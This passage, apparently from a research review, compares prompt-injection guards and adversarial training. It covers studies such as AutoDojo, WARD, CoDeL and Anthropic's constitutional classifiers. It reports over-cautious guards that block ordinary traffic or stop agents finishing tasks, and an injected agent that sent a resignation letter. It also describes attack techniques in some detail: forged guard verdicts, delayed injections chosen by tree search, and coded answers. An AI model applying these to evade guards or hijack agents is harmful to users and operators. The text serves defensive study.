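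In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that Nasr and colleagues' attacker is a useful worst case but a poor basis for a benchmark. They describe it as having the model's weights and full knowledge of the defence, and say that the attacks often involved a person, so others can't easily reproduce them. The objection about weights doesn't apply to the guard results, because only the gradient attack needed weights and Nasr's team didn't use it on guards. But the search did receive scores and outputs that a real attacker might lack.

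### An attacker who sees only successes

AutoDojo replaces AgentDojo's fixed attacks with an attacker who learns only how often an injection worked. Someone who plants a payment instruction in a hotel review, for example, can count the payments that arrive but can't see the failures. The attacker doesn't know which defence is running or what the user will ask, so one injection has to work for many requests. Its score is:

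S(x) = Σ_c 1[the agent carries out the attacker's task in case c]

Here x is the injection, and c ranges over user requests that lead the agent to read the injection. The bracket is 1 if the attack works and 0 if it doesn't, so an injection that works for three requests out of five scores 3.

In each of six rounds, Gemini 3.1 Pro reads a ranking of earlier injections and guesses what kind of defence is active and why some injections failed. It then writes a new injection, which the system tests on the defended agent and adds to the ranking. The search can start from any published attack, so the test can become harder as attacks improve.

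This weaker attacker still got past the guards more often than the fixed attack did. With GPT-4o mini as the protected model, the attack success rate rose from 0% to 28.0% against PIGuard and from 7.2% to 15.4% against Protect AI's detector. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it rose only to 4.6% against PIGuard. Ning Zhang and Chaowei Xiao, who helped develop PIGuard, also worked on AutoDojo, the source of these results.

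Attacks succeeded more often when the user's request was open-ended. Against GPT-4o mini behind PIGuard, they succeeded 17.3% of the time when the request fully specified what to do, and 54.2% of the time when the user told the agent to do whatever a document said, such as completing a to-do list. An injection can then look like another item on the list. An employee who tells the email assistant to deal with everything in the inbox gives the stranger the same opportunity.

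### Comparing results across tests

*PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) introduces a platform that runs many defences and attacks on the same datasets. In its adaptive attack, a small language model first rewrites the injection in ten styles. If none works, the model revises them, making an injection subtler if it was detected and more forceful if it was ignored.

The results are averages over 13 datasets, with tasks such as answering questions from web pages and summarising reports. The protected model was Qwen3 4B, and "fixed attack" here means one that combines several known tricks.

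| Defence | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 99% |
| Prompt Guard | 25% | 92% |
| PIGuard | 22% | 79% |
| SecAlign++ | 7% | 21% |

SecAlign++ comes from the same line of work as Meta SecAlign and hardens the protected model. Its 21% attack success rate is not directly comparable with the 96% that Nasr and colleagues reported for Meta SecAlign, because the two tests used different tasks, target models and attackers. PIArena's attacks came from a model with 4 billion parameters, whereas Nasr and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro. A stronger attacker might have done better against SecAlign++. The defence also lowered the model's average score on ordinary tasks from 74% to 58%.

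Attack success rates from different tests are hard to compare, even for the same guard. Adaptive attacks succeeded against PIGuard 71% of the time in Nasr and colleagues' main result, 79% in PIArena, and 28.0% or 4.6% in AutoDojo. Nasr and colleagues count a pair as broken if any of up to 800 queries works, and PIArena's attack also stops at its first success. AutoDojo's measure is stricter because it counts how many user requests a single chosen injection works for. Results for fixed attacks also disagree. Geng and colleagues found that AgentDojo's standard attack got past PIGuard and worked on GPT-4o 15% of the time, while Ma and colleagues measured 0% on every model they tried.

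Nasr and colleagues warn that their numbers may not be comparable between defences, because they followed each defence's original test where they could. Comparing a fixed and an adaptive attack on the same system within one study is more reliable. In all three studies, PIGuard did much worse under the adaptive attack.

Two other results show that an attacker may not need to optimise anything. Geng and colleagues planted false information in documents that a model used to answer questions, so the attack might contain no instruction. It succeeded 81% of the time both with PIGuard and without any defence. *ASPI* (Sehwag, Shan and colleagues, 2026) kept the attacker's goal the same but changed when the injection reached the agent. In its benchmark, the agent has to ask the user for a missing detail, and the injection arrives with the answer.

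With Gemini 3 Flash, this raised the success rate from 2.2% to 35.7%, and a guard that scanned the messages reduced it only to 27.0%. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the guard cut the rate from 24.3% to 12.3%. Sehwag and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt to the defence, so an attacker who also adjusted the wording might succeed more often.

### What a broken guard is still good for

Nasr and colleagues still consider guards a useful but limited part of a broader defence, since they are easy to deploy and can block unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. Meta's reasoning was similar when it released Prompt Guard.

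Their figures also show how many more queries an attacker needs when there is a guard. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median successful search took 13 queries without a guard and 46 with PIGuard. The medians understate PIGuard's effect because they leave out the 29% of pairs on which the search never succeeded. But Prompt Guard added only eight queries, and it made no difference to the success rate with GPT-5 Mini.

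If the stranger has to send every version to the company's real inbox, each of the 33 extra emails gives the operator another chance to notice, but rehearsing on a good imitation of the assistant carries little risk. PIGuard cut the attack success rate on GPT-4o mini from 52.4% to 28.0% in AutoDojo, where the attacker had only six rounds and saw only successes. All of these tests let the attacker retry without consequences, so they can't show how often a real operator would have caught the attacker before an attack succeeded.

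## Does it help to generate new attacks during training?

Nasr and colleagues blamed the failure of StruQ, Meta SecAlign and Circuit Breakers on training with fixed sets of attacks. Developers can instead keep attacking the model as it changes and train it on the attacks that succeed. Those who do this report much better resistance to attackers who adapt. But most of the evidence comes from the developers' own tests, and when outsiders attacked an early detector trained this way, they got past it every time.

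### People hired to find failures

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, described an early version of this method in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022). Redwood trained a large version of DeBERTa, the encoder family that Prompt Guard 2 also comes from, to recognise "injurious" snippets of text, in which someone gets hurt. It then attacked this classifier with several techniques, added the resulting texts to the training data and trained the classifier again.

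Human contractors labelled all the examples, including the adversarial ones, which should catch rewrites that have become harmless. Redwood wanted a cautious classifier, so it trained the classifier to treat snippets that contractors labelled "unsure" as injurious.

Redwood also measured how long people needed to find a failure. This time tells a defender more than the miss rate on a list of old attacks, because it reflects how much effort an attack on the current version would take. The query counts in Nasr and colleagues' tests measure that effort for automated attacks. But hiring people to attack and label every new version is slow and expensive, so later projects used software to generate the attacks.

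### A detector that has to repeat a secret

DataSentinel, a detector from 2025, instructs a language model to repeat a secret code once and ignore the text that follows, which is the text being tested. The detector treats the text as safe if the model repeats the code, and otherwise flags it on the assumption that the text has changed what the model is doing. In the email example, it would flag a message that made this model look for sales figures instead of repeating the code.

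The detector's model therefore needs to be easy to distract. To evade it, an attacker needs a text that does not distract this model but still controls the protected model. To make such texts harder to find, DataSentinel uses a min-max objective like the one for image classifiers. Training alternates between a gradient-guided search for injections that evade the detector and updates that teach the detector to catch them without raising many false alarms. DataSentinel reports a miss rate close to zero against both hand-designed adaptive attacks and GCG, the token-replacement search.

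Nasr and colleagues then attacked DataSentinel with reinforcement learning. The protected model had to either judge the sentiment of a text or decide whether it was spam, and the attacker tried to make it do the other task by adding words in front of the text. The attack got past the detector in every case. The model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy in both versions of the test, about as well as with no defence.

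In the example Nasr and colleagues published, the added words redefine the model's job instead of telling the model to abandon it. Judging sentiment becomes one step in deciding whether the text is spam. The model's answer also keeps an ordinary format. They consider this kind of change very hard to detect.

This is probably because the search used in training never produced anything similar, since a search guided by gradients is unlikely to arrive at a polite paragraph that redefines a job. The detector could therefore miss almost none of the attacks in its training loop and still fail completely against attacks found by a different search.

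The training may still have helped a little. In a later test by Cao and colleagues, PIArena's adaptive attack succeeded 92% of the time against Prompt Guard but 46% against DataSentinel. However, a detector can also stop attacks by flagging many inputs, whether or not they are malicious. On a set of web pages with pop-ups, DataSentinel's published accuracy and recall imply that it flagged 48.8% of the malicious pages and 48.9% of the harmless ones, which is no better than chance. Its developers did not test it on web pages, so this may be an unfair test, but it makes the 46% hard to interpret.

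### How WARD trains

Cao and colleagues built WARD, the guard for web-browsing agents, in three stages. Its two versions have 0.8 billion and 2 billion parameters, and both started from Qwen models.

The first stage uses 177,585 samples from 709 popular web addresses and ten imitation platforms, such as email and social media sites. The team had an agent do everyday tasks on the real sites and recorded the page's code and a screenshot at every step. Gemini 3 Flash then wrote text to insert into the pages. The attacks have six kinds of goals, including stealing the user's information, taking unauthorised actions, altering the agent's memory and making the agent worse at its task. The guard learns to write its reasoning, the attacker's goal, the location of the injection (the code, the screenshot, both or neither) and a verdict.

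The second stage teaches the guard to resist injections aimed at it. The team added text addressed to the guard to 10,500 malicious samples from the first stage, then trained the guard on these and 10,500 harmless samples.

The third stage generates new attacks in three cycles. Each cycle works like this:

1. An attacking model, again Gemini 3 Flash, receives a page, the user's task, a malicious goal and a place to put its text. It also receives a record of which earlier attempts fooled the guard, both on the same page and elsewhere on the same site, and the guard's reasoning.
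2. A validator, which is the same model with different instructions, checks that the text pursues the goal and rates from 1 to 4 how likely it is to redirect an agent. It rejects weak attempts.
3. The guard judges the attacks that remain. If it passes one as harmless, the team saves that attack. The attacker gets up to five attempts per page and continues until it has ten successes on each site.
4. The team trains the guard on the saved attacks and a matching share of harmless pages. The next cycle attacks the new version on different pages.

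The last step uses reinforcement learning. The guard writes six answers for each page, and training makes the better ones more likely. The reward for an answer is:

- 1 if both the verdict and the location are right
- 0.5 if the verdict is right but the location is wrong
- 0 if the verdict is wrong

Suppose an injection appears only in the screenshot. The guard earns 1 point for answering "malicious, in the screenshot", 0.5 for "malicious, in the code" and 0 for "harmless". Giving only half a point for the wrong location probably matters, because if that answer earned a full point, a guard that flagged the page on a vague suspicion would earn as much as one that had found the injection.

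This method retrains the model in rounds rather than searching for attacks within the training loop, but its attacker writes fluent text that fits the page, which a search over single tokens rarely produces.

### Testing WARD with injections aimed at the guard

To test the second stage, Cao and colleagues added a forged answer to the malicious pages in five test sets. The forged answer copied the format of the guard's output and gave the verdict "benign". The table shows the share of malicious pages each guard caught when the forged answer was in both the code and the screenshot.

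| Test set | 0.8 billion parameters, no second stage | 2 billion parameters, no second stage | Either guard, fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| WARD's own test | 93.2% | 88.7% | 100% |
| Popup | 39.3% | 28.5% | 100% |
| EIA | 82.6% | 25.8% | 100% |
| VPI | 51.0% | 17.3% | 100% |
| WASP | 63.1% | 46.4% | 100% |

VPI contains 306 attacks, many of them in emails and messages. After only the first stage of training, on 177,585 samples, the larger guard caught all of them when there was no forgery. It caught 17.32% with the forgery, which is a few lines addressed to the guard.

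The larger guard did worse than the smaller one on all five sets, perhaps because a more capable model is also better at following an attacker's text. But when the forgery was only in the code, the larger guard did slightly better on average (69% compared with 62%), so size alone doesn't explain the pattern.

After the second stage, both guards caught every attack, wherever the forged answer appeared. The forged answer was not in the training data, and the team chose its format because early experiments suggested that it was harder to detect than a plain instruction. This big improvement took only 21,000 samples.

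However, the test covers a narrow kind of attack. The training used nine texts addressed to the guard, and each contains some claim that the page is benign, as does the forged answer in the test. A guard could catch all ten by treating any verdict on a page as a sign of an attack. Training does little to discourage this shortcut, because the team added the nine texts only to malicious pages and reused the harmless pages from the first stage unchanged. A guard that relied on this shortcut might flag a software manual that shows an example of a guard's output.

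The shortcut would also fail against guard-targeted text that gives false evidence instead of a verdict, such as a claim that the employee's manager approved the request. Testing WARD on such text and on harmless pages that quote real verdicts would show much better whether it has learned to ignore text meant to influence it.

### Testing WARD with attackers that adapt

Cao and colleagues tested the third stage by running the same attacking model on sites that were not in the training data, this time with up to ten attempts per page. The table shows the share of pages on which at least one attempt got past the guard.

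| Guard | Before the third stage | After the third stage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion parameters | 28.75% | 5.62% |
| 2 billion parameters | 21.88% | 3.12% |

With five attempts, the number allowed in training, the team describes the final success rates as near zero.

This improvement barely showed in tests with fixed attacks. Both guards caught at least 99.3% of the attacks in each of the five test sets before the third stage and at least 99.6% after it. A developer who ran only those tests would have seen little reason to generate new attacks, even though doing so cut the adaptive attacker's successes by at least four-fifths.

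This comes close to a direct test of Nasr and colleagues' explanation, because it runs the same adaptive attack against versions of one guard trained with and without newly generated attacks. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the guard that went through the third stage also had more training. A copy given the same amount of extra training on fixed attacks would show how much of the gain came from generating new ones.

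A bigger problem is that the test uses the same attacker as the training, so the guard may have learned how Gemini 3 Flash writes under one set of instructions. Cao and colleagues reply that the attacker writes each text for a particular page and task, so its attacks on new sites differ a lot from those in training. They also say they know of no established benchmark for adaptive attacks on web agents. Both points are reasonable, but the attacker's writing style stays the same when the page changes.

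Ten attempts is also a small number, since most successful searches in Nasr and colleagues' tests of other guards took more. WARD's failure rate rose between five and ten attempts and would probably keep rising with more.

The best evidence that WARD generalises comes from PIArena, where the attacker was GPT-5.1 and the tasks included answering questions, summarising reports and completing code. The guard received plain text and no screenshots. Over 1,700 samples, the attack succeeded 3.23% of the time against the smaller guard and 3.08% against the larger one. The highest rate on any of the 13 datasets was 9%.

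Cao and colleagues don't report how many harmless documents WARD flagged on these tasks, in the main text or the appendix on this test, so false alarms may explain part of the low rate. WARD learned from web pages with screenshots, so it may flag text simply because there is no screenshot.

There is some evidence against this. On WebArena, a benchmark of ordinary web tasks, WARD flagged between 0.20% and 0.35% of the agent's steps, and the agent's performance fell by less than 0.4%. But that test used the kind of input WARD was trained on. Running the PIArena documents through the guard without injections would settle the question and take only one pass over 1,700 texts.

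Even if the false positive rate is low, the 3% result wouldn't show that generating attacks helped, because the team tested only the finished guards on PIArena. The large and varied first stage may account for most of that result, and testing the guard from before the third stage would show whether it does.

Even unlimited training of this kind would probably not fix one failure that Cao and colleagues describe. The user asks the agent to list the first ten used city bikes in Berlin for under €200 on a classified ads site. The attack adds a "Smart Search" box that lists ten invented bikes in exactly the right format. The guard lets the page through, and an agent could copy the false list into its answer without searching.

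The box contains no instructions and looks like something the site might offer. The team expects that a stricter guard would catch more boxes like this, but would also flag more pages where the help is real. To tell the difference, a guard would have to check whether the bikes exist. Geng and colleagues ran into the same limit when they planted false information in documents.

### Training the agent instead of a guard

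The same idea can harden the protected model itself. In *CODEL*, Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026) trained an agent and an attacker against each other. Their system, CoDeL, has no separate guard, so its results are only indirect evidence about guards, but they show more clearly what the generated attacks contribute.

The team began by rewriting 48 of AgentDojo's attacks by hand. They kept the goals and tools the same, but presented the malicious action as part of a plausible workflow and let the agent do several normal steps first. The attacks' success rate rose from 6.2% to 20.8% against Meta SecAlign, from 14.6% to 33.3% against PIGuard, and from 8.3% to 54.2% against a guard called TSGuard.

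CoDeL's attacker therefore looks for attacks that take effect late. For each successful attack, CoDeL counts the turns between the injection becoming visible and the agent's first step towards the attacker's goal. It divides this count by the length of the attacked run or a clean run, whichever is longer, to get a delay between 0 and 1.

The attacker organises its attempts as a tree. It first picks the turn at which to inject, then a method, such as a fake error message or an appeal to authority, and then the exact text. At each level it takes the branch with the highest score:

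score = (k / n) · d + 1.414 · √(ln N / n)

- n is the number of attacks tried through this branch, and k is how many succeeded.
- d is the average delay of the successful ones.
- N is the number of attacks tried through the parent branch.

Suppose the attacker has tried two methods ten times each, so N is 20. The first succeeded four times with an average delay of 0.5, and the second succeeded six times with an average delay of 0.1. The first parts of their scores are 0.20 and 0.06. The second part is 0.77 for both, so the totals are 0.97 and 0.83. The attacker picks the first method, which succeeds less often but takes longer to show. The second part of the score is larger for branches with few attempts, which keeps the search from settling on one method too early.

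In the first round, the agent learns by imitating good behaviour, including corrected versions of runs in which an attack succeeded. From the second round, it learns by reinforcement. Each step is scored on safety (2 for refusing an attack, −8 for carrying it out) and on progress with the user's task (1.2 for advancing it, −2.5 for wasting the turn), with smaller penalties for unclear cases and formatting errors. The score includes progress because an agent that refused everything would be safe but useless to the user.

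Yang and colleagues chose these numbers by asking how suspicious the agent should be before it stops. Acting on a piece of text earns 3.2 points if the text is harmless and −10.5 if it is an attack, while stopping earns −0.5 either way. If p is the probability of an attack, the two choices are equal when:

3.2 · (1 − p) − 10.5 · p = −0.5

This gives p = 3.7 / 13.7, or about 27%, so the agent should stop when it estimates that the probability of an attack is higher than that. The trained agent's actual threshold may differ because training rescales the safety and progress points separately before adding them, which removes much of the effect of choosing −8 instead of, say, −5.

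Over ten rounds, the attacker's success rate fell from 29.4% to 3.2%. The team then froze one side at a time. With the agent frozen, the attacker's success rate rose from 27.3% to 66.2%, so the attacker was getting better. With the attacks frozen, the agent's failure rate fell from 40.4% to 4.5% within three rounds, after which the agent had little left to learn from them.

The team also compared finished agents on AgentDojo tasks held out from training. Without any defence, attacks on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen agent succeeded 36.4% of the time. Training on a fixed set of attacks reduced this to 9.7%, and the full method reduced it to 4.2%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the fixed attacks, and generating new ones more than halved the remaining success rate. The gap might be wider against an attacker who adapts, but the team didn't publish that comparison.

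It did test the finished agent on two suites that were not part of the training, without retraining it:

| Defence | AutoDojo | ASPI |
|---|---|---|
| CoDeL | 8.1% | 12.4% |
| Meta SecAlign | 18.9% | 17.5% |
| TSGuard | not stated | 19.5% |
| PIGuard | about 42% | 29.9% |

These attack success rates are encouraging, especially on AutoDojo, where the attacker adapts to the defence. Yang and colleagues describe ASPI as adaptive too, but it mainly changes when the injection arrives. Both suites are built on AgentDojo, so CoDeL had trained with the same simulated software. The team also retrained Meta SecAlign and the other hardened models itself. This puts all of them on the same data, but the retrained versions may be weaker than the ones their developers released.

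As with WARD on PIArena, the team doesn't report how much useful work the agent did in these two tests. This matters because a defence can block attacks while also stopping the agent from doing its job. In another of the team's results, TSGuard reduced the attack success rate against a Llama agent on AgentDojo to 3.4%, but the agent completed none of its users' tasks while under attack. With CoDeL, the Qwen agent completed 83.1% of tasks under attack in the main AgentDojo test, compared with 43.2% without a defence. It would be surprising if it completed far fewer on AutoDojo, and the team could easily publish the figures to show whether it did.

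The team tested only models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They suspect that larger models would notice a delayed attack sooner, but might also be more easily persuaded by a plausible pretext.

### What training on fixed attacks can still do

It is also possible to improve on ordinary training without generating new attacks. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) compares two methods of hardening five protected models, using the same fixed set of 500 simple injections for both. One method trains the model to give the answer it would have given without the injection. The other trains the model's internal activations at the last few tokens before it starts to reason to match those of the original model without the injection.

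They then used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker against each hardened model. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded nearly every time. On gpt-oss-20b, they succeeded 57.4% of the time after training on answers and 37.0% after training on activations. The order was reversed on fixed attacks, so a developer who relied on those would have chosen the model that was more vulnerable to the trained attackers. In one test set of fixed attacks, 4.4% succeeded after training on answers and 29.6% after training on activations.

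So the training objective matters as well as the source of the attacks. But 37% is still a high rate, and neither method worked on Google's Gemma-4-E4B-it. Shah and colleagues did not combine activation training with newly generated attacks, which seems an obvious thing to try.

### Why outside tests matter

The published evidence for WARD and CoDeL resembles the early evidence for DataSentinel. In each case the developers trained against an attacker they had designed, tested against that attacker and a few others, and reported low failure rates. DataSentinel's failure rate was close to zero until another team attacked it with a kind of search its training hadn't covered.

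WARD and CoDeL seem likely to do better. Their attackers are language models that write fluent, plausible text, so the training probably includes attacks much closer to the one that defeated DataSentinel. WARD also did well against an attacker and a set of tasks that its training didn't include. But a person or a stronger model may still find an attack that neither system's attacker would write, as people did in Nasr and colleagues' contest.

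A convincing outside test would give the attacker a description of the defence and several hundred queries per goal, and would count false alarms or completed tasks on the same material. Cao and colleagues have released WARD's code and models, so other researchers can run such a test.

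## What have companies found when hardening deployed systems?

Anthropic invited 405 outsiders to break a guard it had trained, and offered up to $15,000 for a method that worked. The guard targets jailbreaks that seek help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It isn't designed to detect prompt injection, but parts of its design and testing are useful for injection guards too.

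### Training a guard from a written policy

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, start from a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the guard should block and what it should let through. For chemical weapons, purifying restricted chemicals is on the first list and explaining high-school chemistry is on the second. The team turns these lists into training data and then into a guard:

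1. A language model without safety training writes requests that cover both lists, and answers to them.
2. Software produces many variants of each text by translating it, paraphrasing it or wrapping it in a known type of jailbreak.
3. A model that has read descriptions of known jailbreaks writes new ones.
4. The team trains two classifiers on the results, along with a pool of ordinary harmless text. One classifier reads the user's input and the other reads the protected model's output.

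Anthropic's published method is closer to fixed-set training than to the repeated attacks used for WARD, because it doesn't search for texts that fool the current classifier. Anthropic left out some details for security. The method's main advantage is that a new threat requires only new rules and another run of the same process.

The output classifier has to work while the answer is still appearing on the user's screen. After every token, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. The system can't take back a decision to stop, so training gradually switches from the current score to the highest score so far:

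p_t = (1 − ω) · s_t + ω · max(s_1, …, s_t)

Here s_t is the score at token t, and ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. If the first three scores are 0.2, 0.9 and 0.3, p_3 is 0.3 at the start of training and 0.9 at the end. On a harmless answer, the training loss then penalizes that high score at every later token too, just as a real user would lose the rest of the answer.

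### Thousands of hours of attacks

The outsiders had to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that gets detailed answers to nearly all the questions in a dangerous field. Sharma and colleagues gave them ten questions and counted an answer if it had at least half the detail of one from a model without safety training. The researchers estimate that about 183 people actively took part and worked roughly 4,700 hours in total (90% confidence interval of about 3,200 to 7,400).

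None of the 113 reports that Sharma and colleagues received contained answers to all ten questions. Nine had answers to more than six, but none had more than five when the team required the full detail an unrestricted model would give. Many of the people who submitted the best reports had reworded a question until it was almost innocent, or had obtained very long answers that scored points through volume. The team thinks these people were exploiting the grading more than the guard. Another attempt seemed to succeed completely, but only because a software error let users receive up to 128 tokens after the guard had flagged the answer.

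This result is less impressive because the guard also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. Anthropic then trained a less cautious pair of classifiers for chemical weapons that needed less compute. With them, the system refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts of types held out from training, compared with 14% without them. They raised refusals on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. But the paper reports only automated tests of this more practical pair, using a fixed set of attacks. Its human testing covered the earlier guard, which was too strict to use.

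The team also replayed a sample of the outsiders' prompts against different parts of the first system and found that nearly all the protection against these prompts came from the guard rather than the protected model. The prompts succeeded about 16% of the time against a model without safety training and about 14% against one with it. Adding the input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%.

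### A cheaper guard that reads both sides

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found two weaknesses in the first design. Attackers could get past the input classifier by scattering fragments of a request through harmless text. They could also get past the output classifier by having the model answer in coded language that made sense only next to the question. Such attacks can make the model less capable. One cut Claude Opus 4's score on a set of hard science questions from 74% to 32%, and another cut it to 49%. The gap suggests that a better attack might reduce the model's capability less.

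The team replaced the two classifiers with a single one that reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it. Attackers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the old design and two in 226,000 queries to the new one. The rate fell by about half, but the counts are too small to rule out chance. At the old rate, attackers would find about four in 226,000 queries on average, and two or fewer about a fifth of the time.

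The new classifier cost about 50% more to run than the old pair, so in the next version the team had a small classifier screen all traffic and pass about 10% of it to a larger one. It is acceptable for the small classifier to flag a lot of harmless traffic because a flag only triggers a check by the larger one. Attackers found five serious vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, and no jailbreak got fully detailed answers to all eight of the test's questions. Experts outside the paid programme did find universal jailbreaks for this version, but it took substantial effort.

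In the final version, a probe on the protected model's internal activations does the first screening. The model has already calculated these activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. Its training averages the scores over several consecutive tokens so that one odd token can't cause a whole answer to be flagged. If the probe flags something, the system combines a probe's score with a separate classifier's. The probe also has information that Ball and colleagues' theorem assumes a filter lacks.

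Cunningham and colleagues report that the final version costs 40 times less than the single classifier and flags 0.05% of real traffic. If the old pair cost what Sharma and colleagues reported, the new guard adds about 1% to the cost of running the model. In over 1,700 hours of attacks, nobody found a jailbreak that got fully detailed answers to all eight questions. This is better evidence than the 2025 result because people attacked a guard that a company could afford to run.

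### What carries over to prompt injection

A constitution works well for weapons because the subject is a warning sign, but a stranger's request for sales figures involves no forbidden subject. A developer could still use a written policy to generate injections and harmless lookalikes for a specific application, but the guard would need to see the context as well as the text.

Success also means something different for prompt injection. Anthropic tested whether one method could get answers to every question, because someone building a weapon needs help with many steps, whereas a stranger who wants the sales figures needs to succeed only once. "No universal jailbreak" is therefore a much weaker claim than "no successful attack". In the 2025 test, over 30 reports contained a half-detailed answer to the easiest question and four contained one to the hardest, and an injection test would have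 counted all of these as successes.

Having the classifier read both sides of the conversation is probably the change that carries over best to guards that check proposed actions. A coded answer looks harmless to a classifier that hasn't seen the question, and a guard likewise needs to see the employee's request to judge an action.

### OpenAI's automated attacker

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company hardened the protected model itself, the agent in its Atlas browser. The agent can read pages, click and type on the user's behalf. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack it.

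The attacking model writes an injection and sends it to a simulator, which runs the agent on it and returns the agent's full reasoning and actions. The attacking model can then revise and retest the injection several times before it produces a final version. OpenAI trains new versions of the agent against this attacker and prioritizes attacks that currently succeed. Outsiders can't see the agent's full reasoning, so OpenAI hopes to find attacks before they do.

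In one attack found this way, an email in the user's inbox contained instructions to write a resignation letter. When the user later asked the agent for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive instead. Other attacks led the agent through tens or hundreds of steps, and some used strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human testing or in outside reports.

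This is adversarial training in rounds, much like the third stage of WARD's training, but with an attacker that also learns. OpenAI published no success rates from before or after the update. It released the retrained agent together with stronger safeguards around it, so outsiders can't tell how much either one helped. OpenAI expects that prompt injection will probably never be fully "solved".

The post advises users to avoid broad requests, such as telling the agent to handle all their email. This fits Ma and colleagues' finding that open-ended requests made injections much more likely to succeed.

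### Claude with and without its guards

Anthropic publishes much more detailed figures. Its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports attacks on several models with and without guards. One guard setting uses probes to inspect each tool result before the model acts on it. A stronger setting, called auto mode, adds a classifier that can block dangerous actions, so an attack has to get past both the probes and the classifier.

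The table shows the share of attack attempts that succeeded without and with guards. The guards were probes for coding and computer use, and auto mode for the browser. In every case the model could reason before it acted.

| Model | Coding | Computer use | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% → 2.09% | 7.14% → 5.11% | 31.5% → 0.08% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% → 0.18% | 0.54% → 0.25% | 3.70% → 0% |
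| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% → 0.09% | 2.25% → 1.46% | 0.93% → 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% → 0.41% | 0.82% → 0.46% | 29.7% → 0% |

In computer use, where the agent operates a screen with a mouse and keyboard, the choice of model mattered most. Moving from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 cut the attack success rate by a factor of 13, while adding probes to Opus 4.8 stopped less than a third of the successful attacks. Guards had the larger effect in the browser, where Mythos 5 without them was about as easy to hijack as Opus 4.8, but no attack on it succeeded with auto mode. Auto mode's check on actions may explain why guards did so much better in the browser, although the tests also differed in other ways.

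The gap between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 doesn't measure the effect of adversarial training, because the models may differ in many ways and the card doesn't compare one model with and without training on injections. Mythos 5 resisted attacks very well when coding but not when using a browser, so whatever protected it in one setting didn't carry over to the other.

The coding figures have another weakness. Anthropic tested Opus 5 with an attack tool from the security company Gray Swan that had been optimised against earlier models on the same 40 scenarios. A tool optimised against Opus 5 might have succeeded more often.

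The browser result of zero covers 129 scenarios with ten attempts each. If the attempts were independent, zero successes in 1,290 would still be compatible with a true rate of about 0.2%. Anthropic says its attackers refine attacks by interacting with the model, but it doesn't say whether they could also practise against auto mode. If they couldn't, the attacks on the guard were closer to a static set.

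In an earlier test, Anthropic ran an adaptive attacker against browser agents, with 100 attempts per scenario, and changed only the guards. With Claude Opus 4.5, 8.0% of attacks succeeded without guards, 7.6% with the old guards and 1.4% with improved ones. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rates were 13.8%, 10.8% and 1.9%. The old guards lowered the rate for Opus 4.5 by only 0.4 percentage points, so the fact that a product has a guard is weak evidence that it is well protected.

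### When the attacker tries again

Even if only 0.1% of attempts succeed, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 9.5% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.999^100). Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that on a Gray Swan benchmark, about 0.1% of single attempts against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded, and attackers succeeded in 5–6% of cases after 100 adaptive attempts.

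The "about 0.1%" figure is too rough to show whether the attempts were independent. A true rate of 0.055% would round to 0.1% and give about 5.4% after 100 independent attempts. The figures for an older model, Opus 4.5, are clearer. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been 38% within ten and 99% within 100.

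The main reason for this gap is probably that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose there are n scenarios, and each attempt on scenario i succeeds with probability p_i. The average chance of at least one success within k attempts is:

P(k) = (1/n) · Σ_i [1 − (1 − p_i)^k]

If p_i is 0.1% in all of 100 scenarios, P(100) is 9.5%. If p_i is instead 10% in one scenario and zero in the other 99, the average per attempt is still 0.1%, but P(100) is only about 1%, because the attacker almost certainly succeeds in the one weak scenario and never succeeds in the others. For a given average, unequal scenarios give a lower P(k) than equal ones.

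In the computer-use test of Opus 5, about 15 of the 2,800 unguarded attempts succeeded, all in one of the 14 scenarios. If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed, about nine scenarios would have had at least one success. For a company, the average rate may therefore matter less than whether its own use of the agent resembles the scenario where the attacks succeeded.

Adaptation has the opposite effect, because p_i rises as the attacker learns from failures. The published totals reflect both effects, and two or three numbers are not enough to separate them.

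Anthropic argues that real attackers usually can't practise on the exact system and that they risk detection if they keep trying, which is true of someone who writes to a single inbox. But Anthropic also notes in the same card that one text on a public web page can reach any agent that reads it. If 100,000 agents read the page and 0.1% obey the text, the attacker succeeds 100 times on average without attacking any agent twice. These successes wouldn't be independent either, because a text that works on one copy of a model will probably work on many others doing a similar task. The attacker may therefore get far more than 100 successes or none at all.

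### Comparing companies

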